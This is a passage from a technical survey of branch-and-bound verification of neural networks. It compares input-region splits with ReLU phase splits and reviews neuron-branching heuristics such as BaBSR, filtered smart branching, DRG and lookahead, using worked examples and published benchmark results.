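The only clear loss is on property 8, which is false on the single network tested, so its node count depends heavily on how soon the search happens to find a counterexample. The gains on true properties are better evidence, although most are modest.

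### The enclosure gradient

Koller and colleagues also look for the coordinate that contributes most to the relaxation's looseness, but with a single backward pass. Their tool encloses the network's outputs in a zonotope and measures its size by the F-radius, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of its generator matrix. For a box with half-width rᵢ in coordinate i, the score is

s(i) = rᵢ · ∂(F-radius)/∂rᵢ.

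The gradient passes through the whole enclosure, including the approximation errors of the unstable neurons. Unlike the gradient of the network itself, it therefore reflects how those errors shrink with the box.

The F-radius still measures the whole spread of the output, including real variation. On q, nearly all of the spread comes from the term 10·x1, so this rule also splits x1 first.

The backward pass scores all coordinates at once, and computing the enclosure takes most of the time. According to Koller and colleagues, one iteration takes time proportional to the number of layers times the cube of the number of generators. There is at least one generator per input coordinate, so this time also grows steeply with the input dimension.

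*Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019) notes that a verifier may split either an input coordinate or a neuron at every step. Koller and colleagues give neurons a matching score, with the approximation error in place of rᵢ, and split whichever coordinate or neuron scores highest. They compared this with a rule that uses the network's gradient at the centre of the box. The average number of subproblems fell from 8,580.5 to 620.3 on ACAS Xu and from 6,334.1 to 1,478.1 on a sentence-classification benchmark. The share of solved problems on ACAS Xu rose from 98.4 to 99.5 per cent. Both rules could also split neurons, so these figures don't measure the effect of the choice of coordinate alone.

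### Shrinking a box without cutting it

A linear lower bound that fails to prove a property can rule out part of the input region. At c = 1.1, on the quarter of the square where both inputs lie in [0, 1], the bound from the corner calculation is f ≥ 0.6 − (x1 + x2)/2. A counterexample there needs x1 + x2 ≥ 1.2, and since neither input exceeds 1, both must be at least 0.2. The verifier can shrink the box to [0.2, 1] in both coordinates and compute a new bound, which lets it shrink the box again to [0.4, 1]. After five rounds only the point (1, 1) remains, and the output there is 0.1.

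Koller and colleagues' verifier applies up to eight rounds of this refinement to each new box. Shrinking the quarters this way reduces the proof at c = 1.1 from 55 boxes and 55 bounds to seven boxes and 27 bounds. Each round takes 2(c − 1) off the side of the box. At c = 1.01 that is only 0.02, and halving the box achieves much more. The refinement also makes up for the bad first cut on q. In the left half, two rounds confine x2 to at most −0.62, where both ReLUs are inactive and the bound is 0.1.

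In their experiments, refinement reduced the average number of subproblems on ACAS Xu from 1,611.2 to 651.5, but the average time rose from 0.7 to 0.8 seconds. They attribute this to the low input dimension, which already makes plain input splitting fast. On the sentence benchmark, refinement raised the share of solved problems from 80.8 to 89.2 per cent and cut the average time from 1.6 to 0.3 seconds.

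## When each kind of split wins

A common rule of thumb is to split the input region when a network has few inputs and to split phases when it has many. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, for example, advise users of their tool to choose mainly by the number of input dimensions. But other properties of a problem should matter too, and the way the two splits work suggests a prediction for each:

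| Property of the problem | Should favour | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Many inputs | Phase splits | The number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of coordinates cut |
| Many unstable neurons | Input splits | One cut can stabilise many neurons, while a phase split is certain to stabilise only one |
| Many layers | Input splits | A smaller box tightens the bounds from the first layer onwards |
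| Small margin | Phase splits | Boxes must shrink until the relaxation error falls below the margin, while a leaf with every phase fixed is exact |
| Correlated neurons | Phase splits | Fixing one neuron can fix its near-copies |

A fair test would keep the bounding method fixed and change only the kind of split. Most published comparisons change both, and often the rule for choosing a split as well.

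### Five inputs and 300 neurons

Bunel and colleagues ran their tools on 188 ACAS Xu properties, with one processor core and up to two hours per property. BaBSB, which tries a cut along every input coordinate, solved 98.40 per cent within one hour. Reluplex, which splits phases, solved 79.26 per cent in two hours. BaBSB reached that share about a hundred times faster.

This is weaker evidence for input splits on networks with few inputs than it looks, because the two tools differ in much more than the split. BaBSB uses the triangle relaxation, recomputes the neurons' bounds in every subproblem and calls the commercial solver Gurobi. Reluplex starts from a weaker relaxation and uses the free library GLPK, which is probably slower.

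BaB and reluBaB make a cleaner comparison because both use the triangle relaxation and recompute all bounds with linear programs. BaB cuts the longest edge of the input box, while reluBaB splits the first unstable neuron in the earliest layer that has one. They solved similar shares of the properties, and Bunel's group conclude that the kind of split matters little when a network has few inputs. Their time per node was also similar, averaging 2.11 seconds for BaB and 1.69 for reluBaB on a subset of 20 properties, so the similar results don't come from one method searching a much larger tree faster.

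One possible reason is that reluBaB starts in the first layer, where a phase split cuts the input region along a hyperplane. Its early splits are therefore slanted input cuts. The choice of cut mattered more than the kind of split. BaBSB differs from BaB only in how it picks the coordinate, and it needed about a tenth as many nodes on the subset.

On ACAS Xu, reluBaB solved far more properties than Planet, which keeps its old bounds after a split. In a separate test, Bunel and colleagues repeatedly shrank a box around the minimum of f. Rebuilding the relaxation at each step gave tighter bounds than changing only the input limits, and the difference was larger on an ACAS Xu network than on a shallow one. Recomputing the bounds after a split of either kind therefore helps more on deeper networks. Depth gives input splits an advantage mainly over verifiers that keep most of their old bounds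 after a phase split, as the method of Wang and colleagues does to save time.

The shallow network in that test predicts whether two vehicles will collide. It has six inputs and 59 hidden units, and some of its 500 properties have a margin very close to zero. Most tools, including both input splitters and phase splitters, solved all 500 in about ten seconds, but reluBaB was much slower. So input splitting still works on a network this small when the margin is tiny.

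### One cut, many neurons

Zhang and colleagues tested the two kinds of split on a related problem. Their tool computes part of a network's preimage, the set of inputs whose outputs satisfy a given condition. It divides the input region and finds linear lower bounds on each part. In each part, the points where the bounds are positive form a polytope on which the condition certainly holds. The tool stops when the polytopes cover a target share of the preimage, here 75 per cent. Each split replaces one part with two, so the number of polytopes also measures the number of splits.

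One study compared input and phase splits on neural controllers for three simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and joining another aircraft in formation.

| Task | Inputs | ReLUs | Polytopes (input splits) | Polytopes (phase splits) | Time (input splits) | Time (phase splits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 4 | 128 | 3 | 106 | 4.2 s | 12.6 s |
| Lunarlander | 8 | 128 | 36 | 134 | 35.1 s | 14.2 s |
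| Dubinsrejoin | 8 | 512 | 2 | 226 | 3.6 s | 34.9 s |

They give the same explanation as the first table, that an input split can stabilise several neurons at once, while a phase split handles one per step. The largest difference is on the network with the most ReLUs, which fits this explanation, though three tasks is a small sample.

The rules for choosing a split also favor input splitting. For an input split, the tool tries halving the region along each coordinate, bounds both halves, and keeps the best cut. For a phase split, it picks the neuron that divides the region's volume most evenly, without checking how much the bounds improve. A better rule for choosing neurons might narrow the gap between the two kinds of split.

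Input splits took more than twice as long as phase splits on Lunarlander, despite producing fewer than a third as many polytopes, because the tool tries every cut. With eight inputs, it bounds 16 halves per decision, and it needed about one second per polytope, compared with a tenth of a second for phase splits. Zhang and colleagues report that the same rule can easily exceed a graphics processor's memory on an image with 784 pixels.

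The rule needs a good way to score cuts as well as enough memory. An earlier version compared only the volumes of the polytopes, but in the first steps the polytopes were often empty for every possible cut, so the rule had no basis for choosing one. The current version also measures how close sampled points come to satisfying the bounds. This change reduced the number of polytopes by 43.6 per cent on average across the control tasks.

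### Image networks

Bunel and colleagues used two convolutional networks with 784 inputs as their image classifiers, one with 1,226 ReLUs and one with 4,804. They first screened their tools on easy properties, those that the MILP encoding from the table of verifiers could solve within 100 seconds. BaBSB solved some of them but did much worse than the MILP encoding.

BaBSB spends its time choosing splits and recomputing bounds. Each choice takes two estimates per pixel, and each new box takes up to two linear programs per ReLU, or as many as 2,452 on the smaller network. Only the time spent on the estimates comes from splitting the input. reluBaB also recomputes the bounds with linear programs, and it solved none of the properties.

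Planet, Reluplex and Neurify, which all split phases, solved none either. On these networks, an input splitter beat four phase splitters, contrary to the rule of thumb. BaBSR, a phase splitter that computes bounds and chooses neurons quickly, passed the screening, as did ERAN, a tool from ETH Zurich that solves mixed integer programs in its complete mode. The best tools for image networks do split phases, as the rule of thumb holds, but splitting phases alone does not make a tool good at them.

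On the full set of properties, BaBSR beat the MILP encoding at every difficulty level on the larger network. On the smaller network, it was ahead on easy properties and slightly behind on the hardest.

More inputs also make verification harder for phase splitters. Bunel's group trained small networks to tell odd digits from even ones, using between 5 and 784 features of each image. Solving times rose with the number of features for almost every method. One likely reason is that more inputs allow more phase patterns. This test set contains only 27 problems, so the trend is rough.

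The number of inputs a network accepts can also differ greatly from the number that vary in a particular property. Zhang and colleagues took a digit classifier with 784 inputs and let only a small patch of pixels change, each over its full range. They split phases throughout:

| Patch | Pixels that vary | Polytopes | Share of preimage covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3, centre | 9 | 1 | 100% |
| 4 × 4, centre | 16 | 678 | 43% |
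| 7 × 7, corner | 49 | 7 | 86% |

The tool could not reach its 75 per cent target with 16 central pixels, but reached it easily with 49 in the corner. Zhang and colleagues suggest that central pixels have more influence on the output and leave more neurons unstable. Input splitting might be worth trying in the harder case, because it would have only 16 of the network's 784 inputs to split. They did not run that comparison.

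### Two copies of one network

Bunel and colleagues built a set of 81 problems, TwinStream, to study correlated neurons. Each network contains two copies of a smaller network, with the same weights and inputs. The last layer subtracts one output from the other and adds a positive constant m, so the output f is always m. The property f > 0 is therefore true with margin m. Relaxing each neuron separately loses the correlation that makes the copies cancel.

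The networks in this set have between 5 and 25 inputs. The input-splitting tools BaB and BaBSB performed worst on them and the MILP encoding performed best, although the rule of thumb would suggest input splits for at least the smallest networks. Bunel and colleagues conclude that phase splits are preferable when layers contain highly correlated neurons, even if the network is small.

A network with a single pair of neurons shows why. On the usual square, let

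f = m + ReLU(t) − ReLU(t), where t = x1 − x2,

and suppose the verifier treats the two ReLUs as separate neurons. The triangle relaxation allows the first to output 0 and the second to output 1 at t = 0, so the lower bound is m − 1. One phase split fixes t ≥ 0 in one child and t ≤ 0 in the other. If the verifier recomputes the bounds, the second ReLU is stable in both children and the two copies cancel. The tree has three nodes for every positive m up to 1. (With the old bounds it has seven, also for every such m.)

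Input cuts along x1 and x2 work much worse. If the line t = 0 is a diagonal of a square box of side s, the box has a lower bound of m − s/2, so it stays open until s is less than 2m. Halving x1 and x2 in turn takes 59 nodes at m = 0.1, 123 at m = 0.05 and 251 at m = 0.025.

In the running example, each halving of the margin added 24 nodes, because only the four corner boxes stayed open. In the present example, f equals m everywhere, so every box on the diagonal stays open. The effect of a small margin on input splitting therefore depends on how much of the region has an output near the minimum.

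This gets worse with more inputs. If t depends on d inputs, the border t = 0 has d − 1 dimensions, and halving the margin multiplies the number of boxes along it by about 2ᵈ⁻¹. For the largest TwinStream networks, which have 25 inputs, that factor is about 17 million.

Bunel and colleagues note that the TwinStream weights are random, so the networks may not resemble trained ones. An ordinary classifier is unlikely to contain two identical copies of one network, but a verifier that compares two runs of the same network, as SABRE does, works with much the same structure.

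### Controllers in a feedback loop

The choice changes again when the verifier has to analyze a controller together with the system it steers. A neural feedback system repeatedly computes its next state from its current state and the controller's output. *Closing the Loop* describes CLIPPER, a verifier for such systems, which must show that every trajectory reaches a goal set and avoids unsafe states. CLIPPER unrolls the loop into one graph with a copy of the controller and the system's equations for every time step, and bounds both the equations and the controller's neurons with linear functions.

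At any step, CLIPPER can split a neuron of the controller or cut the range of one state variable. A cut at step 0 is an ordinary input split, but a cut at a later step has no counterpart when verifying a network on its own. The later cut tightens the bounds on every equation that uses the variable at that step, whereas the effect of cutting the initial states must first pass through all the earlier steps and their relaxation errors.

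An experiment with 96 subproblems per run compared cuts at any step with cuts at step 0 only. Cuts at any step made the final set of possible states 1.4 times smaller on Unicycle, a model of a wheeled vehicle, and 1.7 times smaller on a spacecraft's attitude controller. But they took 25 per cent longer on Unicycle and 15 per cent longer on the attitude controller, and input splitting could have processed more boxes in that time.

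CLIPPER solved ten of the 12 instances in a 2025 competition benchmark for neural control systems. It proved six of the eight specifications that hold and computed the set of reachable states for the four that don't. CORA solved eight instances, and immrax, a tool based on interval analysis, solved seven. Two solvers based on mixed integer programs supported only four instances each and solved all of them, but they were much slower. They took 562 and 984 seconds on the first version of the TORA benchmark, while CLIPPER took 0.7 seconds. CORA was faster than CLIPPER on Unicycle and on two navigation problems, probably because CLIPPER describes each set of states as a box, which fits badly when the set rotates.

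Proving that a Lyapunov function V decreases at every step is also hard near the equilibrium, the state where the system should settle. V is zero there both before and after the step, so the margin by which V decreases shrinks to zero as the state approaches the equilibrium. The verifier has to treat a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium separately and use small boxes close to it.

For a rough count of the boxes this can take, suppose the verifier can prove the condition on any box whose width is at most a fifth of its distance from the equilibrium. The layer of states between distance r and 2r, measured by the largest coordinate, then takes 20ᵈ − 10ᵈ boxes for d state variables, whatever r is. That is 300 boxes for two variables, 150,000 for four and 63 million for six. Halving the radius of the excluded neighbourhood adds another layer with the same number of boxes.

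Having few inputs therefore doesn't guarantee a small tree. Li and colleagues still use input splitting for these conditions. Phase splits can't simply replace it, because the equations often contain sines or products of state variables, and only the network parts of the problem have phases to fix.

### Choosing at every node

A verifier can use more than one kind of split in the same tree. The simplest way to combine them, used in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, is to split the input region only when phase splitting times out. Zhang and colleagues instead have the user pick one kind for the entire run.

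Choosing between the two kinds of split at each node requires a score that can compare them. CLIPPER propagates bounds backwards, computes the gradient of the final bound with respect to each state variable and each neuron, and splits where the gradient is largest. The enclosure gradient of Koller and colleagues is another such score.

There is little evidence about how much such a mixture gains over the better single kind of split. *Closing the Loop* has two ablations, which test the relaxation and the placement of the state cuts but not the neuron splits. Koller and colleagues compared two rules, but both were mixtures, so their comparison doesn't measure the gain either.

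In the running example, a hybrid verifier can choose a bad split. Suppose it tries every split and keeps the one with the best bound on its worse child. At c = 1.7 it cuts x1, which completes the proof. At c = 1.1 it also cuts x1, because this raises the bound from −0.9 to −0.567 and a phase split doesn't raise it. But two levels of phase splits would have finished the proof in seven nodes. After the cut, no single split of either kind proves either half, so the hybrid's tree has at least 11 nodes. The first phase split helps only when followed by the second, so a score based on one split doesn't reflect its value.

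### What to check first

A practitioner can learn most of what matters for choosing a split from a few quick computations. The first is to count the input coordinates that can vary, since a property of a large image network may let only a few pixels change. The next is to look for nonlinear operations other than ReLUs. If the relaxation loses most of its precision on a sine or a product, splitting ReLU phases won't recover it.

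One pass of bound propagation over the whole region gives the number of unstable neurons. If there are k, splitting on phases produces at most 2ᵏ leaves, however small the margin. Ten unstable neurons give at most 1,024 leaves, so there is little reason to split a high-dimensional input box instead. With hundreds of unstable neurons and only a few inputs, input splits are the better first attempt, unless many neurons in a layer have nearly proportional weights, as in TwinStream.

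How well phase splits perform can also depend on whether the bounding method uses the constraint that comes with each split. Zhang and colleagues measured the constraint's effect on a digit classifier whose pixels could each change by up to 0.09. Their tool reached its target of 75 per cent coverage with 563 polytopes when it used the constraint, but covered only 16.5 per cent with 733 polytopes when it did not. A poor result for phase splits in a tool that drops the constraint may therefore be weak evidence about phase splits in general.

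If these checks don't settle which kind of split to use, the most direct test is to run both for a few minutes on a sample of the properties, with the same bounding method, and compare how fast the lower bound rises over time. Comparing only node counts can mislead, as it would on Lunarlander, and so can comparing only the first split.

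## Choosing which neuron to split

A verifier that splits on phases must choose which neuron to split, often from hundreds of unstable ones. The choice matters even on the tiny network g, where a verifier that keeps its old bounds after a split needs seven search nodes if it splits the shifted neuron first and three if it splits the plain one first.

The best neuron is the one that leads to the smallest tree. Write N(P) for the number of nodes in the smallest tree that proves the property on a subproblem P. If the lower bound on P is positive, N(P) = 1. Otherwise

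N(P) = 1 + minⱼ [N(Pⱼ⁺) + N(Pⱼ⁻)],

where j runs over the unstable neurons, and neuron j is active in Pⱼ⁺ and inactive in Pⱼ⁻. The ideal rule picks the j that gives this minimum.

Finding the best tree is impractical because it would take far more work than finishing a bad one. In each subproblem, an unstable neuron can be active, inactive or not yet split, so k unstable neurons allow up to 3ᵏ different subproblems. For 20 neurons that is about 3.5 billion, while a tree that splits all 20 in any fixed order has at most 2.1 million nodes.

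### Strong branching

The usual substitute comes from integer programming. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, describe full strong branching, which computes the lower bounds of both children for every possible split and keeps the best split. If L(P) is the lower bound on P, the score of neuron j is

min(L(Pⱼ⁺), L(Pⱼ⁻)).

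With k unstable neurons, strong branching computes 2k bounds per split. The verifier can reuse the chosen neuron's two bounds, so strong branching computes k times as many bounds per split as a rule that chooses without computing any. It saves time only if it makes the tree more than k times smaller. On the larger image network of Bunel's group, the verifier can solve fewer than 1,800 linear programs in an hour, and choosing the first split among 500 unstable neurons would take 1,000 of them.

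Strong branching is also short-sighted. It gives both neurons of the running example a gain of 0, because only the second split raises the bound. This does no harm while the two are equally good, but it does once another neuron offers a small gain straight away. Add two inputs x3 and x4, also between −1 and 1, and let

r = f(x1, x2) + 0.1·(1 + x3 − ReLU(x3 + x4)).

The new term has a minimum of 0, so the true minimum of r is still c − 1. The triangle relaxation lets the term fall to −0.1, which makes the root bound c − 2.1, or −0.4 at c = 1.7. Splitting the third neuron removes this error and raises the bound to −0.3 in both children, while splitting the first or second neuron raises neither child's bound. Strong branching therefore splits the third neuron first. Each child then still needs the whole seven-node tree, for a total of 15 nodes. A verifier that splits the first neuron and then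 the second reaches a bound of 0.6 at all four leaves, so it finishes with seven nodes and never splits the third neuron.

### Gradient scores

A cheaper approach gives every neuron a score without trying any split. According to Bunel and colleagues, Neurify ranks its unstable neurons by gradient. The simplest score of this kind is the steepest slope of the output with respect to the neuron's output,

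sⱼ = max |∂f/∂hⱼ| over the subproblem.

One backward pass with interval arithmetic bounds this slope for every neuron, just as it does for the input coordinates in ReluVal.

On r the slopes are 1, 1 and 0.1, so this rule splits one of the first two neurons first and gets the seven-node tree. But the slope doesn't depend on how loose a neuron's triangle is. On g both slopes have size 1, so the rule ranks the good and bad first splits equally. A neuron with bounds −0.01 and 5 has a triangle that is at most 0.01 too high, so splitting it removes almost no error, but the rule still ranks it above a neuron with bounds −2 and 2 whenever its slope is slightly larger.

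### BaBSR

BaBSR, the method from Bunel's group that splits on ReLU phases, scores each neuron by estimating how much splitting it would raise Wong and Kolter's fast lower bound. BaBSB uses the same bound to compare ways of splitting the input domain.

Bound propagation works backwards from the network's output. When it reaches a neuron with output h, the lower bound on f contains a term a·h for some coefficient a. The triangle's upper side has slope ρ = u/(u − l). Its height at z = 0 is e = −ul/(u − l), which is the triangle's largest error.

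- If a is negative, the bound uses the upper side of the triangle, so a·h ≥ aρz − |a|e.
- If a is positive, it uses the parallel line through the origin, so a·h ≥ aρz.

The pre-activation z contains the neuron's bias b. The neuron therefore adds the following constant to the lower bound:

| State of the neuron | Constant |
|---|---|
| Unstable | ρab − e·max(−a, 0) |
| Active | ab |
| Inactive | 0 |

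The gain from a split is the new constant minus the old one. BaBSR takes the smaller of the two gains, and its score is the absolute value:

s = | min((1 − ρ)ab, −ρab) + e·max(−a, 0) |.

The verifier splits the neuron with the largest score. A single backward pass gives the coefficient a for every neuron, so it also gives all the scores.

A split changes the coefficient of z from aρ to a or to 0, which in turn changes the coefficients in all earlier layers and those of the inputs. The formula leaves out these further changes, and computing them would take up to two more backward passes per neuron. Bunel and colleagues ignore them because they found that the constant terms usually make up most of the improvement when the weights in each layer have similar sizes.

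In the running example, both neurons have a = −1, b = 0 and e = 1, so both score 1, but the real gain from splitting either one first is 0. At the root, the linear bound is the constant c − 2. With the first neuron active, it becomes c − 1 − (x1 + x2)/2, whose minimum on the square is also c − 2, because the constant term rises by 1 and the minimum of the input term falls by 1. The bound improves by 1 only after the second split.

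The score is a wrong estimate of the next step, but it leads to the better choice on r. The three neurons score 1, 1 and 0.1, so BaBSR starts with the first or second neuron and finishes in seven nodes, compared with 15 for strong branching. The score counts all the error that a triangle adds to the constant term, including error that one split can't remove from the bound.

That success is partly luck, because the score depends on how the network is written. Suppose the same network takes x1 + 1 and x2 + 1 as inputs, so that both ranges start at 0. The function and the region are unchanged, but the first neuron now has a bias of −2 and scores 0, while the second still has no bias and scores 1.

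Taking the absolute value can also favor the wrong neuron. On g, the plain neuron scores 1. For the shifted neuron, a = 1, b = 0.5 and ρ = 0.625, so the smaller estimated gain is −0.31. This means one child's bound is expected to get worse, but the absolute value turns the estimate into a score of +0.31. The plain neuron still has the higher score, and the proof takes three nodes, but the shifted neuron would have been chosen if its predicted loss had been greater than 1.

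Bunel's group add two rules based on experience. They found that splits in the sparsest convolutional layer often barely improve the global lower bound, so BaBSR considers that layer only when all other scores are small. When every score is close to zero, BaBSR stops using the formula and can, for example, pick at random, with a preference for the less sparse layers. In the version that De Palma and colleagues describe, the backup is the score t = e·max(−a, 0), which leaves out the bias.

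The same calculation works for other kinds of split. Fukuda and colleagues use it to estimate how much a split on the difference between two runs would improve SABRE's bounds.

### BaBSR on two image networks

BaBSR outperformed the MILP encoding, which Bunel's group call MIPplanet, at every level of difficulty on the larger of the two image networks. On the smaller network, it was ahead on the easier properties but fell slightly behind on the hardest of the 1,200. Both methods used the same neuron bounds. ERAN was the weakest of the three on the smaller network but beat MIPplanet on the larger.

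Bunel and colleagues suspect that BaBSR's rough estimates stop being useful after many splits. The difference between the networks fits this explanation. An hour allows about 21,000 linear programs on the smaller network, at 0.17 seconds each, but less than a tenth as many on the larger one, where the search may end before the estimates become unreliable. However, the experiment doesn't test BaBSR's score separately, and MIPplanet's own cuts and branching rules may also help more in a long search.

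The score is weakest on correlated neurons. It is computed as if splitting one neuron left the bounds of all the others unchanged, but in the TwinStream networks one split can fix the phases of a whole group of neurons. BaBSR was among the worst phase-splitting methods on those networks. A variant called BaBSRL did better by using linear programs to recompute the bounds in one layer after each split.

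### Scoring the point where the proof fails

BaBSR uses a triangle's largest error, which occurs at z = 0. But at the input that gives the lower bound, the neuron's z may have a value where the triangle is almost exact. Li, Song and Li therefore measure the error at that input (*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, 2026).

Their rule, called DRG, starts from the linear bound f ≥ w·x + d that bound propagation has already produced. On a box, the minimum of this bound is at a corner x*, which takes the lower limit of every coordinate with a non-negative weight and the upper limit of the others. Unless x* turns out to be a counterexample, the rule takes each neuron's pre-activation z* at x* and computes

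s = |a|·(upper side of the triangle at z* − ReLU(z*)) if a < 0, and s = 0 otherwise.

Li and colleagues built their rule in α,β-CROWN, which bounds neurons with a positive coefficient from below by a line with an adjustable slope. The verifier can reduce the error from this line by optimising the slope, so the rule gives these neurons a score of 0. The verifier can't adjust the upper line, so only a split can reduce the error there.

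They illustrate the idea with two neurons of equal weight. One has bounds −2 and 18, and its pre-activation at x* is 8, where the triangle is 1 too high. The other has bounds −4 and 4, and its pre-activation is 0, where the triangle is 2 too high. A rule that prefers wide intervals would split the first neuron, while DRG splits the second. The example is weaker evidence against BaBSR, which would also split the second neuron if the biases were zero, because its scores for the two would be in the ratio 1.8 to 2.

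In the running example the root bound is constant, so x* is the corner (−1, −1). The first neuron's pre-activation there is −2, where its triangle is exact, so it scores 0. The second neuron's pre-activation is 0, and it scores 1. Splitting the second neuron raises the bound at (−1, −1) from c − 2 to c − 1, but the minimum is still c − 2, now at another corner. DRG's split removes the error at one minimizer, but the bound can be just as low at another point. DRG then picks the first neuron in each child, which completes the usual seven-node tree.

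Li and colleagues replaced the parts of the score one at a time to see which mattered. Measuring the error at the centre of the box instead of at x* raised the average number of branches from 8 to 11 on one CIFAR-10 network, Deep, and from 52,884 to 79,847 on another, Wide. Using the real network's gradient instead of the coefficient a raised the average from 8 to about 311,000 on Deep. Also counting the lower line's errors raised it from 578 to 43,855 on a third network, Base, averaged over the problems that both versions solved. So the choice of coefficient and counting only the upper line's errors seem to matter more than the exact point where the error is measured.

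### Filtered smart branching

All the scores so far come from a single pass. De Palma and colleagues introduced filtered smart branching (FSB), which uses such scores to shortlist splits and then tries them.

1. For every unstable neuron, compute a modified BaBSR score and the backup score t.
2. In each layer, shortlist the neuron with the highest value of each score, which gives at most two neurons per layer.
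3. For each shortlisted neuron, compute a lower bound for both children. FSB uses the better of two fast methods, CROWN and the bound of Wong and Kolter.
4. Split the neuron whose worse child has the highest bound.

An ACAS Xu network has six layers of 50 ReLUs, so FSB computes at most 24 bounds per split, while strong branching could need 600.

In the notation used here, the modified score takes the maximum of the two estimated gains, whereas BaBSR takes the minimum. De Palma and colleagues say this change favours splits that improve both children, but their formula does the opposite because it measures the gain in the better child. The fourth step is what favours splits that improve both, because it compares the worse child of each split.

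The real bounds in the third step make FSB more accurate than BaBSR but as short-sighted as strong branching. On r, all three neurons are in one layer and the third never has the highest score, so the shortlist contains only the first or second neuron and FSB produces the seven-node tree. If the third neuron is in a second layer of its own, it is shortlisted, its real gain of 0.1 exceeds a gain of 0, and the tree grows to 15 nodes.

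De Palma and colleagues report that FSB makes the tree much smaller than earlier heuristics do. Their complete verifier, BaDNB, was up to 50 times as fast on average as earlier ones, but it also has new bounding algorithms and runs on a graphics processor, so that figure doesn't measure the branching rule. Li and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, because they ran BaBSR, DRG and FSB inside the same verifier, α,β-CROWN:

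| Network | Branches: BaBSR | DRG | FSB | Seconds: BaBSR | DRG | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 | 8 | 6 | 9.80 | 7.07 | 10.27 |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 | 52,884 | 19,768 | 25.18 | 30.90 | 19.61 |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 | 48,757 | 34,936 | 40.66 | 29.37 | 26.11 |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911 | 996 | 651 | 8.53 | 9.64 | 8.40 |

These are averages per problem. FSB needed the fewest branches on every network, and it took 22 per cent less time than BaBSR on Wide and 36 per cent less on Base. On Deep it was slightly slower than BaBSR, even though its tree was far smaller. Most Deep problems end at or near the root (BaBSR's median is one branch), so choosing neurons better can save little time.

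DRG did well on typical problems and less well on a few hard ones. On Wide it needed no more branches than BaBSR on 83 per cent of the problems, and no more time on 93 per cent, yet its averages are worse. It also timed out on 4 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for BaBSR and 2 per cent for FSB. On Base it averaged 48,757 branches over all problems but 578 over those that both versions in the earlier test solved. A handful of problems therefore account for nearly all the branches, and averages like these can easily change with another sample.

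According to *Closing the Loop*, α,β-CROWN uses a version called k-FSB by default, whose small shortlist greatly reduces the computation per step but leads to slightly worse choices. For activation functions other than the ReLU, a related rule avoids a full pass for every candidate by carrying linear bounds from the candidate neuron straight to the input.

### Looking two splits ahead

Trying two splits in a row can reveal a gain that trying one split misses. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a general procedure for this. The verifier shortlists some neurons with a quick-to-compute score and simulates a split on each. In each child, it picks a second neuron with an ordinary heuristic and simulates splitting it. It then scores the resulting subproblems, combines the scores into one number per candidate, and restores its original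 state. FSB is the special case that looks only one split ahead.

On r, a two-step search that scores splits by the lower bound would find the right neuron. Splitting the first neuron and then the second raises the bound by 1 in all four grandchildren, while splitting the third and then the first raises it by only 0.1. The result depends on the heuristic that picks the second split, and BaBSR picks well here because the second neuron still scores 1 after the first split, while the third scores 0.1.

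Each candidate adds six simulated subproblems (two children and four grandchildren), so ten candidates add 60 per decision. Davis and colleagues therefore look ahead only at the top of the tree, where a bad choice affects the most nodes, and use the ordinary heuristic deeper in the tree. They tested this in two verifiers.

The first was Marabou, an SMT-based verifier that grew out of Reluplex. If a split fixes p other neurons in one child and q in the other, its score is pq/(p + q + 1), which favours balanced splits. Fixing five neurons on each side scores 2.3, while fixing nine on one side and one on the other scores 0.8. The table shows how many problems Marabou solved within 30 minutes with this heuristic and with a second, pseudo-impact, each alone and with lookahead. Pseudo-impact tracks how much earlier splits on each neuron have helped.

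| Benchmark | Problems | BaBSR | With lookahead | Pseudo-impact | With lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAP | 235 | 30 | 47 | 19 | 24 |
| NN4Sys | 120 | 80 | 80 | 82 | 94 |
| MNIST 20×20 | 500 | 183 | 192 | 130 | 141 |
| MNIST 2×256 | 500 | 370 | 369 | 405 | 407 |
| MNIST 4×256 | 500 | 281 | 286 | 298 | 295 |
| MNIST 6×256 | 500 | 248 | 254 | 240 | 240 |

The largest relative gain is on NAP, whose specifications describe input regions by patterns of active neurons. Plain BaBSR solved 30 problems there and lookahead solved up to 47, but the gain depends on lookahead's settings. Davis and colleagues varied its depth setting from 1 to 10 (probably the number of tree levels that use it, since they otherwise look two splits ahead on the top five levels). Lookahead solved 47 problems at setting 5, 45 at setting 10, and 36 at each of settings 1, 4, 6 and 8. Raising the number of candidates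 from 10 to 20 reduced the 47 to 39. Lookahead beat plain BaBSR in every case, but a gain of about six problems seems more typical than 17.

On the three larger MNIST networks, the differences are small and two of them are losses. Lookahead also wastes time on easy problems, such as one NAP problem that took 0.22 seconds without it and 2.48 seconds with it. On a hard NN4Sys problem, though, seven seconds of lookahead cut the total from 538 seconds to 66.

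The second verifier was α,β-CROWN, tested on convolutional networks for image classification. Lookahead replaced FSB in the first five rounds of the search, scoring 15 candidates by how far the neurons' bounds shrink. It solved two more problems in total than FSB. On true properties that needed branching, Davis and colleagues report average speed-ups of 15 to 24 per cent, but the average times given alongside imply 7.5 to 22 per cent, so the lower range is safer. Using lookahead for one, five or ten rounds made little difference to the times, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from the first choice.

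### Lemmas from simulated splits

Simulated splits can also determine the phase of neurons that the verifier doesn't split. Suppose the pre-activation g of a neuron in a later layer has a lower bound of −0.35 at the root, so the neuron is unstable. A simulated split on the plain neuron gives g a lower bound of 0.9 in one child and 0.4 in the other. Every input lies in one of the children, so g is at least 0.4 everywhere, and the later neuron is active throughout the subproblem, whichever neuron the verifier splits.

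The smaller of a neuron's lower bounds in the two children and the larger of its upper bounds are both valid in the parent. Marabou keeps these tighter bounds as lemmas. The lemmas made no difference on NAP. On NN4Sys, where BaBSR solved 80 problems with or without lookahead, the average time was 127 seconds for BaBSR alone, 148 with lookahead but no lemmas, and 115 with both. Lookahead therefore made the search slower there unless Marabou also kept the lemmas.

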